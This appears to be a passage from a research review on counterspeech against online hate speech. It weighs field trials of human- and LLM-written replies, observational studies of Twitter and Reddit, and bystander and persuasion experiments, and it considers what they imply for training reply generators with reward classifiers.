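Generic empathetic messages lowered deletion by a similar amount, 2.62 points (p = 0.055). By a rough calculation, comparing the two empathy groups combined with the control group gives a p-value of about 0.01, which makes a real effect more plausible but still falls short of the stricter standard. People wrote the generic messages, so if empathy discouraged deletion in this trial, the effect did not require a language model.

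Bär and colleagues also compared tailored replies with generic ones. Users who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a generic warning (p = 0.032). This difference was no longer significant (p = 0.107) when the analysis allowed effects to differ for subscribers to X Premium, whose posts X promotes. After adjusting for differences between users, tailored empathy led to toxicity 2.80 percentage points higher than generic empathy (p = 0.048). The unadjusted gap was 6.75 points.

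Both comparisons suggest that tailored replies did worse than generic ones, but this does not mean they did worse than no reply. Rogers reports in the research overview *Automatically Generating Counter-Speech* that the machine-written replies were associated with an increase in hateful posts, but the significant increase was relative to generic warnings. Compared with those who received no reply, people who received tailored warnings wrote only 0.09 more hateful posts, and after adjustment the estimate was slightly below zero.

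Premium subscribers may have reacted worse to empathy than other authors did. Tailored empathy had a less favourable effect on their later hateful posts (p = 0.012), and both kinds of empathy had a less favourable effect on their toxicity. These comparisons were made in addition to the others, so another trial needs to confirm the results.

The evidence that tailoring failed to help is stronger. Custom replies written by a language model for each post did no better, on any outcome, than five stock warnings posted in rotation.

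#### A pretest that passed

Bär and colleagues had some reason to expect tailored warnings to work better than generic ones. They had surveyed 500 people to check whether Llama 3 could write a convincing warning, and participants were equally likely to recognise a warning whether Llama 3 or a person had written it. On X, however, Llama 3's warnings were followed by more hateful posts than the generic ones were.

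The survey measured whether a message was recognisable as a warning, so it could not show whether the warning would work on its recipient. A classifier that rewards a model for following a strategy has the same limitation. It might score the generic and tailored warnings equally highly, even though authors behaved differently after receiving them.

### Why empathy and warnings changed places

Hangartner and colleagues ranked empathy above warnings in 2021, and Gennaro and colleagues found that perspective-based replies raised the deletion rate by 3.6 percentage points. In 2024, however, tailored empathetic replies lowered the deletion rate by 2.9 points.

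Chance is a good explanation for some of the disagreement. In the earlier trials, the estimated effect of empathy on later hateful posts was around 0.1 standard deviations. Bär and colleagues consider low statistical power an unlikely explanation because they had more participants than earlier researchers, but they divided them among five groups. With about 530 participants in each group, a simple comparison has only a 37% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Their data on later posts are compatible with a small benefit from empathy.

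The difference in deletion results is harder to explain by chance. The gap between +3.6 and −2.9 points is about 3.6 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Either the messages, the authors or the platform had changed in some way, or one of the trials has an unidentified flaw.

Changes at X could explain the difference from the earlier trials, which ended before Elon Musk took over the platform in October 2022. Bär and colleagues suggest that people who post hate speech there now face fewer repercussions and so are harder to persuade. Rieger and Haim (2026), in *Threat and Remedy*, describe how the platform cut back moderation under Musk and cite evidence that hate speech is much more common where moderation is absent. But warnings did best, which would be surprising if these users had stopped fearing consequences. The warnings may still have worked because they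 mentioned employers, relatives and the law, which X's owner does not control. The Nigerian celebrity adverts also reduced hateful posting on X after the takeover, so messages could still influence users there.

Bär and colleagues also suspect that recipients recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them. They did not ask the recipients, and the explanation fits only part of the results, since the generic empathy messages written by people reduced deletion about as much. The trial also cannot separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of machine writing, because people wrote the generic replies and a model wrote the tailored ones. Separating them would require two more groups, one receiving generic replies from a model and the other tailored replies from people.

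Length and tone could explain why both kinds of empathy did badly. The sample reply from the 2021 trial used ten words to call the post painful for Jewish people to read. The generic empathy messages in 2024 were about four times as long and named no group. One ends, "Let's commit to kindness and build connections, not divisions." Llama 3's replies did mention the group under attack, but they were also preachy, with lines such as "Let's focus on building bridges, not stereotypes." The man in the housing thread might feel some discomfort if told he has hurt his neighbour, but only irritation if lectured.

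Length does less to explain the difference between the two kinds of warning, because the generic warnings were slightly longer than the tailored ones. They differed more in content. The generic warnings were mostly about what the author stood to lose. The tailored ones usually began with a statement that the post was harmful or offensive, and some also included advice such as "It's important to respect all religions and promote inclusivity."

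The posts and the people who wrote them also differed. Gennaro and colleagues studied xenophobic tweets. The 2024 search list included "terror", "redneck" and "parasite", and the published examples of posts that received replies include one calling Joe Biden a Nazi and another calling the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. An appeal to empathy with an attacked group makes little sense as a reply to an insult against a politician, whereas a warning about the poster's reputation fits almost any post. If the sample contained many such insults, that alone would have favoured warnings.

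Wording and the choice of posts look like the most promising of these explanations, because each applies to both the generic and the tailored empathy messages. Neither has been tested directly. The Reddit bot experiment does not settle whether empathy or warnings work better, because its three kinds of message had statistically indistinguishable effects and none warned the author of a post about their own future. Developers have no good evidence for a reward that always scores one strategy above the other.

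### Talking to a chatbot in private

In *Taming toxic talk*, the one later field test of generated messages, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) invited Reddit users to talk privately with a chatbot instead of answering them in public. The study ran from August 2023 to April 2024 with the help of moderators in seven communities. Everyone invited had recently posted a comment that was removed and that Perspective had scored as highly toxic. Such comments include ordinary insults as well as hate.

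The study had 893 participants, about 12% of the people invited. The researchers assigned them to a control group or to a chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4. In the first wave, the chatbots discussed the removed comment, and some of them told stories or cited the community's rules. Many participants found the chatbots condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them ask about online behaviour in general, or about something the participant was not proud of.

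The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which the participant reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. The researchers had also changed the invitation, and the response rate had dropped from 20% to 9%, so part of the improvement may have come from attracting more cooperative people.

None of the chatbots significantly changed participants' toxicity over four weeks, compared with people who had agreed to take part but had no conversation. Foote and colleagues could have missed a small effect, because their 893 participants were spread over several groups. They also found that participants with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbots may have worked best on people who had little to change.

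This is a problem for any reward computed from how a conversation goes. Such a reward would have scored the second set of chatbots much higher, because their participants were calmer and more thoughtful, and several promised to do better. But the researchers had no evidence that those participants then posted fewer toxic comments. Outcome classifiers trained on Reddit threads also count civil replies as a sign of success, and they have much less data about the author than Foote and colleagues had.

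### Models that nobody has tested

No field experiment published by December 2026 appears to have tested counterspeech from a current frontier model. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are all more than two years old. A newer model might avoid preaching, make better use of images and earlier comments, or recognise when not to reply. It might also be better at provoking people. Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and saw no qualitative difference from Llama 3's replies, but they compared only the text, and the comparison tells us little about models released since.

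No one appears to have run such an experiment with a model trained by reward to write counterspeech. Developers had trained the chat models in these trials on human preferences about answers in general, and the researchers steered them with prompts. Hong and colleagues never posted their generator's replies, and the people who evaluated CoARL judged only the text. So there is no field measurement of whether raising a counterspeech reward changes the behavior of people who write hateful posts.

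## Observational studies of counterspeech online

Observational studies examine the replies people already post to hate speech online. This lets researchers compare more styles of reply over longer periods than the field trials, which tested only a handful of messages. These styles include insults, which people use every day but researchers could hardly have sent in a trial. Because nobody assigned the replies at random, researchers have to separate the effect of a reply from whatever led somebody to write it.

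### How politeness can look effective

Suppose 1,000 people each write a mildly hateful post, 1,000 others each write a vicious one, and every post gets one reply. Whatever the reply, 20% of those who wrote mild posts and 60% of those who wrote vicious ones later post hate again. Polite replies go to 80% of the mild posts but only 20% of the vicious ones, and the rest get rude replies. Of the 1,000 people who get a polite reply, 280 post hate again, compared with 520 of the 1,000 who get a rude one. Politeness has no effect in this example, but it seems to cut later hate almost in half because most polite replies go to mild posts. The severity of the post is a confounder, meaning something that influences both the reply and the outcome.

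Matching is one common remedy. Researchers pair each author who received a polite reply with one who received a rude reply to an equally severe post, then compare the two groups. In this example, the difference would disappear. But with thousands of posts, a classifier has to judge severity, and it makes mistakes. If it misclassifies one post in five, the matched groups still differ by about 18 percentage points, down from 24. Matching also can't correct for anything missing from the data, such as whether the two people know each other.

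Researchers can also follow a discussion, or a whole platform, over time. They predict the amount of hate at each point from earlier hate and the style of the surrounding messages. Accounting for earlier hate keeps them from blaming the latest reply for hostility that was already there. It doesn't control for outside events, such as a terrorist attack, that change both how people argue and how much hate they post.

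### Four years of German Twitter

*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on 1.15 million tweets from 130,127 conversations between 2015 and 2018. Each conversation began with a tweet from a German news organisation, journalist, blogger or politician. Two organised groups took part. Reconquista Germanica supported the anti-immigration party AfD, and Reconquista Internet formed in 2018 to counter Reconquista Germanica. Annotators labelled 15,692 tweets, and classifiers trained on these labels scored the rest for hate and for style of argument.

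The researchers looked at the conversations on three levels:

- For pairs of tweets, they found cases in which one user tweeted, a second replied and the first tweeted again in the same conversation. They matched replies that used a given style with replies that didn't, and compared the first user's next tweet.
- For whole discussions, they fitted a time-series model to each of 3,569 conversations with at least 50 tweets.
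- For the platform, they fitted the same kind of model to daily averages over 1,461 days.

Plain opinions without insults preceded the least hate and toxicity on all three levels, whether or not the writer gave facts. For discussions and days, they were also associated with less extreme speech, meaning tweets that resembled those of either organised group. The effects mostly appeared in the next tweet or on the same day and then faded. Lasser and colleagues call the effects on the next tweet small in absolute terms but relatively large against a baseline probability of hate of around 20%. At that baseline, a fall of one percentage point would mean 5% less hate.

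Sarcasm, a category that included irony and cynicism, was associated with less hate, toxicity and extremity within discussions, especially when the organised groups were present. Its link with hate in the next tweet was weaker, and Lasser and colleagues called this link unreliable in their 2023 preprint. Constructive comments, such as those that gave facts, asked honest questions or pointed out contradictions, were followed by less toxicity but more extreme speech. Angry, fearful or disgusted tweets were generally followed by more hate.

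#### Doubts about plain opinions

The study mostly compares tones of political argument, so its finding about opinions is weaker evidence for a style of counterspeech than it appears. The classifiers labelled every tweet in a conversation, whether or not it answered hate and whichever side its writer was on. For example, a supporter of Reconquista Germanica who stated a view without insulting anyone was counted as offering a plain opinion.

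The daily result may also arise partly from how the categories are defined. A plain opinion contains no insult by definition, and the hate that annotators looked for often consists of insults. On a day when more tweets are plain opinions, fewer are therefore likely to be hateful, even if no tweet influences any other. The models adjust for hostile remarks about other groups, which should remove some of this overlap.

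The comparison of tweet pairs avoids that problem because the reply and the outcome come from different people. Lasser and colleagues matched these pairs on the classifier scores of the first tweet, its position in the conversation, the size of the conversation and how active the first user was. Matching balanced the groups well for every style except plain opinion, where some differences remained. They also widened their confidence intervals to allow for mistakes in classifying the reply, but this doesn't remove the bias from misclassifying the tweet it answered.

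The pairs leave out everyone who stopped tweeting in the conversation after the reply. If an insult silences the milder users and provokes the angriest, only the angriest remain in the data, and insults seem more harmful than they are. A plain opinion that embarrassed the man in the housing thread into silence would not be counted as a success.

Mentioning any social group also preceded more hate, even when the writer treated both groups equally, but confounding by topic is a particular problem for this result. The stranger in the housing thread mentions refugees because the man has just attacked them. Conversations about refugees attract hate anyway, so leaving the word "refugees" out of a reply might not reduce it.

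#### Organised counterspeech

Garland, Young and colleagues (2020) had already studied the same conversations in *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*. They suggest that counterspeech may help to curb hate, especially when people organise it, but they make no causal claims. Hate dipped briefly after Reconquista Internet formed in April 2018, but Lasser and colleagues note that mass protests across the political spectrum took place that summer. A time series of this single case can't separate the group's effect from that of the protests.

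### Newcomers to hate communities

The German study measured what people said if they stayed in a conversation. *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people came back after their first comment. The researchers studied newcomers to 25 Reddit communities where hate was normal, and compared those who received a reply to that comment with similar newcomers who received none. They measured the proportion who later posted in another thread or another hate community.

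Polite counterspeech made almost no difference to the proportion of newcomers who came back. After hostile counterspeech, the proportion was 0.88 times as high as without a reply. For example, if 50% would have come back without a reply, 44% came back after a hostile one. But hostile replies had no detectable effect on whether people were still active anywhere on Reddit over the following year. The newcomers who didn't come back may have given up on hate, or taken it to another part of the site or to another platform.

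Lee's (2024) university news article, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*, quotes Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, warning that hostility "drives negativity, and could create flame wars". The 2024 study had not measured these effects.

Only about 31% of the comments that the study's main classifier marked as counterspeech were correctly labeled, although a version with 50% precision gave similar results. Many of the "hostile counterspeech" replies may therefore have been ordinary insults from fellow members. An earlier paper by the same team, *No Love Among Haters* (2023), found that attacks and negativity within hateful communities were associated with newcomers leaving. Insults may drive people away whether or not the person making them opposes hate.

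Hickey and colleagues also matched newcomers only roughly, using the age of their account and the position, sentiment and length of their first comment, but not whether that comment was hateful. People who open with a hateful comment may be both more likely to draw counterspeech and more committed to the community, and so more likely to come back whatever anyone said to them. If so, counterspeech would look less effective than it was.

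#### The larger study in 2026

The team has since revised the study, and its main conclusion has changed. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, analysed 16,513 newcomers across 104 communities and used a large language model to detect counterspeech. Many of the replies it detected were very short, such as "Says who" in response to a newcomer's remark about illegal immigrants and "ok incel" in response to another's about women voting.

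In this version, newcomers who had posted hate were less likely to stay in the community if they received counterspeech. The researchers found no association between a reply's toxicity and its effect on whether people stayed, but toxic counterspeech made further hostility in the same discussion more likely.

The two versions contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they define hostility differently. The 2024 version counted a reply as hostile if Perspective scored it as an attack on the person it answered, while the 2026 version reports results for toxicity, a separate Perspective score. The two scores were almost uncorrelated in the 2024 data, and toxicity had no clear effect on whether people returned in either version. Personal attacks may still drive newcomers away, but the evidence for this comes from the weaker dataset.

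Hickey and colleagues' estimate of the benefit of counterspeech held under most changes to their method, but it was no longer significant when they combined a different matching method with the strictest standard for detecting counterspeech. It was also generally not significant for people making their second or third comment, although those samples were much smaller. The researchers speculate that many of the newcomers who left were only trying out beliefs that other communities forbid. A reply that puts off such a newcomer might not affect a long-standing member.

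#### The outcome decides the winner

Across the two versions, the style that looks better depends on what the researchers counted.

| Outcome | Version | Style that looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Posting again in a hate community | 2024 | Hostile |
| Posting again in a hate community | 2026 | No clear difference |
| Number of threads joined in the next four weeks | 2026 | Toxic |
| Further hostility in the same discussion | 2026 | Non-toxic |
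| Activity anywhere on Reddit over the next year | 2024 | No clear difference |

Someone who wants people to leave hate communities could use the 2024 result, or the count of threads, to argue for harsher replies, but someone who has to read the discussion would want milder ones. The German study and the Reddit studies also handle silence differently. Lasser and colleagues exclude people who go quiet in a conversation, while Hickey and colleagues count a newcomer who never posts in the community again as a success. A harsh reply that silences people will therefore tend to look better in the Reddit data than in the German data, even if it has the same effect in both places.

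As in the field trials, none of these outcomes includes the people under attack.

### Comparison with the trials

Observational studies and experiments agree most closely on the direction of the effect. Several randomised trials found at least one kind of reply that reduced later hate, and in the 2026 Reddit study counterspeech made hateful newcomers less likely to stay. *Racism Is a Virus* (He et al., 2021), a study of anti-Asian hate on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic, also found that exposure to counterspeech reduced users' hate speech. Hickey and colleagues object that this study and the one by Garland and colleagues didn't separate hostile replies from polite ones, so hostile replies could account for some of the apparent benefit.

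Studies agree less about style. Sarcasm did well on German Twitter, whereas humour had no consistent effect in the 2021 trial of empathy, humour and warnings. In that trial, a reply that named the group under attack and appealed to empathy increased deletions, although the German results would suggest not mentioning groups. These comparisons are loose because sarcasm and humour overlap only partly, and because the trials compared each message with no reply, while Lasser and colleagues compared one style of reply with other replies.

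The trials deserve more weight on what causes people to post less hate, because random assignment removes the confounding that matching can only reduce. But their samples are small, so the observational studies could still be right about a particular style of counterspeech.

Observational studies can't settle whether empathy or warnings work better, a question the trials left open. Lasser and colleagues found too few empathetic tweets to analyse. They counted pointing out negative consequences as a constructive comment, along with facts and honest questions, so they have no separate result for warnings.

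### What a classifier learns from these conversations

Hong and colleagues trained their outcome classifiers on the same kind of data, taken from Reddit threads, without any matching. Such a classifier learns which replies precede good outcomes, and it can predict those outcomes accurately even if the replies make no difference. In the invented example, it would correctly predict less hate after polite replies. A generator rewarded for that prediction would learn to be polite to everyone, but this would not change the behavior of people who write vicious posts.

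Giving the classifier the hateful post as well as the reply helps only to the extent that the text predicts what the post's author will do. Suppose the wording of a post indicates its severity correctly four times out of five, and the tone of the reply provides the remaining information because the people replying know something about the author. Among posts that look alike to the classifier, those with polite replies would still be followed by hate about 18 percentage points less often. The reward would credit the generator with that difference, even though a generator that is polite to everyone has no information about the author and does not change what the author does.

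More data of the same kind would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error. The data also contain few examples of some styles worth testing. If empathy is as rare elsewhere as it was on German Twitter, a classifier could not reliably estimate its effect, even though it had the best record of any strategy in the early trials. And if the reward is based on whether people return to a hate community, the outcome used in the 2024 Reddit study, it could train a generator to insult them.

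## Survey and laboratory experiments on bystanders and targets

Even if the stranger's reply doesn't change how the man in the housing thread posts, it may still affect the nurse and the four hundred other readers. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Research Review* explains this through norms, the unwritten rules about what a group considers acceptable to say. If nobody objects to the man's comment, a neighbour may conclude that most people on the page agree with him. An objection corrects that impression and shows the nurse that at least one person is on her side. It also makes it easier for the neighbour to speak, because she needs less confidence in her opinion once somebody else has voiced it and expects less retaliation if she is not alone.

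Researchers can test these ideas by showing people the same thread with and without a reply. Some experiments record only what participants say they would do, while others record what participants do on a simulated social network. The two kinds of experiment can produce different results.

### What bystanders say they would do

*Tackling hate speech online* (Jia and Schumann, 2025) reports a July 2022 experiment in which 250 UK adults saw a Twitter thread where one user answered another with anti-Chinese abuse. A control group saw no counterspeech. Each of four other groups saw a different type of reply, which explained why the view was wrong, called on others to step in, changed the subject, or insulted the abusive user. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to take each of eight actions, such as reporting the tweet, comforting the victim, sharing the tweet or ignoring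 it.

Jia and Schumann found one of the nine effects they had predicted. Counterspeech that changed the subject raised bystanders' intention to ignore the hateful tweet from 3.62 to 4.16. They conclude that counterspeech had no overall effect on bystanders' intentions, and that changing the subject may backfire by making an attack seem less serious.

With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.57 standard deviations. It had roughly a 7% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1, about the size that the field trials of empathetic replies found for later hateful posts. Some outcomes also had little room to improve. For example, the control group rated its likelihood of sharing the hateful tweet at 1.46 on a scale that starts at 1.

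The published averages also suggest that changing the subject may not be a special case. The educational reply raised the intention to ignore the tweet almost as much, to 4.10, but Jia and Schumann had not predicted this and did not test that pair. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.02, before correcting for the many possible pairs. People may ignore a hateful post because a reply has made it seem trivial or because somebody has already dealt with it, but the question did not distinguish between these reasons.

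Jia and Schumann asked about intentions twice, the second time after reminding participants that their answers were confidential. The second time, participants were more willing to educate the author and less willing to express a view similar to his. If they had been hiding unpopular answers, the reminder should have had the opposite effect. Stated intentions seem to depend partly on how often and in what way researchers ask.

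#### Replies from a chatbot

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied replies from a chatbot called Civilbot. The 52 participants were aged 18 to 27, were interested in sensitive topics and usually stayed silent when they saw hate. On an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, each participant read eight hateful posts, each followed by a reply from an account labelled as the platform's bot. GPT-5 wrote the replies, and the researchers checked that each one followed one of eight strategies. The strategies covered every combination of a question or a statement, a friendly or a sharp tone, and an appeal to reason or to emotion.

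Participants rated appeals to reason higher than appeals to emotion, both on argument quality and on how far they accepted the argument (p < 0.001 for each). But none of the three choices significantly affected their confidence in answering hate or their willingness to join in. A generator rewarded with such ratings would learn to give reasons, but these results provide no evidence that this brings more readers into the discussion.

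Wang and colleagues report that confidence and willingness rose modestly after the replies. But every participant saw a reply every time, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same questions twice.

In interviews afterwards, some participants said that a good reply encouraged them to join in, while others felt that they no longer needed to. A weak reply discouraged some participants. One said, "AI knows this topic better than me, yet it performs poorly", and did not know what to do next. Others wanted to step in because the bot had missed the point. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who are confident in their own ability correct a bad reply, while less confident people take it as a sign that the task is hard.

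These are people's own accounts of what influenced them, so they don't show how common each reaction is. They do point to a problem with any reward that counts how many people join in. Such a reward could favor a clumsy reply that irritated readers into correcting it over a reply that satisfied everyone. The civility score that Hong and colleagues used to train their outcome classifier has this weakness, because each new civil commenter improves it.

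### What bystanders do in an imitation forum

Cypris (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*, measured both intentions and behaviour. In one of his experiments, 856 German adults visited a mock forum up to five times over two weeks, where they could read news stories and read and post comments. In each of the first three sessions, they saw four hateful comments. One group saw counterspeech replies to three of them, while the control group saw only neutral replies or none. The fourth had no reply in either group, and Cypris recorded who answered it. Neither group saw counterspeech in the last two sessions.

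After each session, participants also rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that users of the forum speak out against hate speech.

| Session | Wrote counterspeech, control group | Wrote counterspeech, counterspeech group | "Users speak out", control group | "Users speak out", counterspeech group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 17.1% | 3.09 | 4.37 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.6% | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| 3 | 16.3% | 18.1% | 2.95 | 4.80 |
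| 4 (no counterspeech shown) | 20.6% | 26.5% | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| 5 (no counterspeech shown) | 17.5% | 25.3% | 3.31 | 3.76 |

Across all five sessions, people in the counterspeech group answered the hateful comment 20.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% in the control group (p = 0.014). Cypris also asked participants how likely they would be to oppose a hateful comment in a hypothetical forum. Both groups gave almost the same answer, about 3.5 out of 7, so a survey of intentions alone would not have detected the effect.

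The two measures concerned different places, so this doesn't prove that intentions are a poor guide to behaviour. Participants may have learned that people speak out on this forum but not come to expect the same elsewhere. If so, counterspeech on the newspaper's page could embolden people there without changing what they do on other pages.

Cypris attributes about half of the effect to the perceived norm. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because the gap in perceived norms was widest in session 3, when the two groups behaved almost alike. Most of that gap had closed by session 5, when their behaviour differed most. The researchers randomised the replies but not the beliefs, so something else about seeing counterspeech may explain why people wrote more of it. Cypris found a smaller role for a second belief, that the hateful comments were serious.

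*Sanctioning hate*, a 2023 conference abstract, also reports that participants who could see earlier counterspeech were more likely to write some themselves. They came to see hate speech as less appropriate, but they did not come to see objecting to it as more acceptable. This fits better with the idea that people need a reminder of why they should object than with the idea that they need permission.

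#### Writing less hate

In *Normative change and culture of hate* (Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter, 2018), 180 German crowdworkers commented on nine pictures in a forum about refugees, feminism, gay and transgender rights, and poverty. Each worker saw one of four versions of the forum. The baseline version had two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments under each picture. Another had no hostile comments, and a third had only friendly ones. The fourth kept the hostile comments but added a rebuke under each, such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

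Raters who did not know which version a worker had seen scored the 1,469 new comments from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile). Compared with the baseline, rebukes lowered average hostility by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −0.45 to 0.17). Removing the hostile comments lowered it by 0.39 points, which was significant. The baseline group wrote 24 very hostile comments, the group that saw rebukes wrote 18, and the group that saw the hostile comments removed wrote 4.

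Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter conclude that people are influenced more by what others do than by what others approve of. This would be a serious limitation for counterspeech. Readers learn from a reply that somebody disapproves, but the original comment stays up, so they also see that people there write such things.

The experiment provides limited evidence that removal works better than counterspeech. The 0.25-point difference between the two is within the margin of error. The rebukes also replaced one friendly and one neutral comment, so participants who saw them had fewer good examples to follow. In addition, participants had to comment on every picture, and nobody could reply to them. Real bystanders can stay silent, and seeing someone rebuked for a hateful remark may deter them from posting one.

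#### Reminders before the feed

Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, appealed to norms before people saw any hate. They showed 4,081 Americans either no message or one of seven, then had them scroll through 14 posts in a copy of a Facebook feed. The messages asked participants to let negative emotions cool, or to consider what others would do, what others would approve of, what they themselves thought was right, what was rational, how other people might see things, or how their actions would affect their reputation. The researchers counted every reaction, comment and share.

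None of the seven messages significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts. For the most harmful ones, the researchers used a model to estimate 1.15 actions per ten posts without a message and 1.14 after the message about what others would do. For the most harmless posts, the same message raised engagement by 68%, from 1.65 to 2.77 actions per ten posts. A message about what others approve of raised likes for harmless posts from 1.27 to 2.16 per ten posts.

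These are actions rather than intentions, although nobody else was there to see them. The total also counts an angry reaction to a racist post the same as a like, so it could stay flat while approval turned into disapproval. After the norm messages, angry reactions to harmful posts seemed to rise and comments seemed to fall, but neither trend was significant.

The same result would look like a success to a developer who measured the harmful share of engagement. With equal numbers of the most harmful and most harmless posts, that share would fall from 41% to 29%, even though harmful posts attracted as much activity as before. General reminders also differ from replies to particular posts. In one Twitter field trial, replies may have reduced likes on hateful tweets, but the evidence was weak.

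### AI help for people who write replies

If counterspeech encourages more counterspeech, a developer could use a language model to help bystanders reply to hate instead of having the model reply. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested such help with 550 people who answered posts sceptical of Covid-19 vaccines. One group wrote alone, and the others had an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which offered help through preset buttons, answered open-ended requests, or rewrote a finished draft.

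Writers with an assistant rated their own replies as more effective, at 5.98 to 6.16 out of 7 compared with 5.69 for those who wrote alone, but felt that the tone was less their own. Rewriting made replies longer, more complex and richer in factual claims, and writers tended to rate replies with those qualities as more effective. No vaccine sceptic or bystander read the replies, so the ratings show only how effective writers thought their own replies were. Li and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to hate speech, where empathy may matter more.

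The assistants did not significantly increase willingness to post the reply in public (p = 0.46). Li and colleagues still suggest that AI help could draw more people into counterspeech, because writers who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it. That correlation could arise because confident people give high ratings on both questions.

The trial can't show whether believing in a reply makes people more willing to post it. Even if it does, the assistants' boost to that belief would raise willingness by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which a trial of this size would probably miss. The main analysis also left out about 30 people who had an assistant but never used it, so the comparison is no longer fully random. Nobody posted anything, so willingness to post is only an intention.

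### How replies affect the people under attack

None of the experiments above measured whether counterspeech left targets less distressed, made them feel safer or kept them in the discussion. Jia and Schumann could have measured this, because half of their participants were Chinese or part Chinese and belonged to the group the tweet attacked. These participants answered the same questions as everyone else about what they would do as bystanders.

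Zapata, Sulik and colleagues (2024) came closer in two online experiments with 329 and 269 UK participants, who judged illustrated incidents of hate speech. Participants judged the incidents less harmful when three bystanders objected than when all three stayed silent, but a single bystander's response made no difference. The researchers conclude that opposition reduces perceived harm only when most of the people present join in. If the same is true online, one generated reply might do little for the nurse unless her neighbours add their own. However, the experiments measured how harmful the incidents seemed to onlookers, not how distressed the targets were.

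Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) state in their expert report, *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, that counterspeech can reduce negative effects on targets, and cite two studies. Cypris describes one of these, by Van Houtven and colleagues, as evidence that targets react less negatively to the hateful author's group when a member of that group objects. This benefit could keep relations in the town from getting worse, but the nurse could think better of her neighbours and still be too frightened to comment.

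It may also matter to the nurse whether a person or a machine wrote the reply. Some bystanders who read Civilbot's replies found its expressions of solidarity hollow. One said, "I don't care who it stands with; it's just typing words", and added that they would believe a real person. If targets feel the same way, a model could learn to write exactly what a supportive neighbour would write and still give her less support than the neighbour would.

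## Persuasion and prejudice-reduction experiments

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on persuasion and prejudice, far more than on counterspeech. The results suggest how much a short public reply could change attitudes, how long the change might last, and whether behaviour would change too. Most participants volunteered, gave the message their attention and responded in private. The man in the housing thread did none of these things, so a reply will probably affect him less.

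### Smaller effects in larger studies

In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. The interventions reduced prejudice by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, enough to raise a rating of Black people from 40 to about 48 on a 100-point scale of warmth. They doubt this average because larger studies found much smaller effects.

| People who received the intervention | Studies | Average effect (standard deviations) |
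|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 74 | 0.61 |
| 26–34 | 74 | 0.42 |
| 35–48 | 75 | 0.37 |
| 49–77 | 70 | 0.34 |
| 78 or more | 73 | 0.19 |

As with the Twitter trials, significant results from small studies tend to be overestimates, and journals prefer to publish significant results. In one experiment, people who imagined a pleasant meeting with a member of another group became less prejudiced by 0.86 standard deviations. A replication across many laboratories found a reduction of 0.10. When Paluck and colleagues extrapolated the trend in laboratory experiments to a study with no sampling error, they predicted an effect close to zero. The 0.19 estimate is safer because it comes from actual studies rather than extrapolation.

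About three quarters of the studies tested "light touch" interventions, which are inexpensive and take less than ten minutes. In the largest of these studies, the average effect was 0.16. One light-touch intervention asked participants to watch a three-minute film clip and imagine how a character felt. Reading a two-sentence reply takes less effort than that, so 0.16 is a generous estimate of the reply's effect. Interventions that used peer influence, the category closest to counterspeech, had an average effect of 0.20 in the ten largest studies.

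The review also covers experiments in which researchers told people they were prejudiced, as many replies to hateful posts do. This approach assumes that people want to be free of prejudice. Nearly two thirds of all the studies in the review used college students, who may well want that, but Paluck and colleagues warn that the general public may resist.

### Dialogues with a chatbot

Studies of conversations with language models have used larger samples and found larger effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. The dialogue reduced belief in the theory by about 20%.

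*Science*, which published the trial, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, which cut the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044 but left the 20% reduction in place. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. A review cited by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that such dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across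 nine trials.

In one of the later experiments, reported in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 US adults who believed at least one of six such theories. In January 2025, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. The second talked to the same model about working from home. The third read only a statement, much like a one-line reply, that called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory without arguing against it. Everyone rated their belief and their view of Jews from 0 to 100 before and after.

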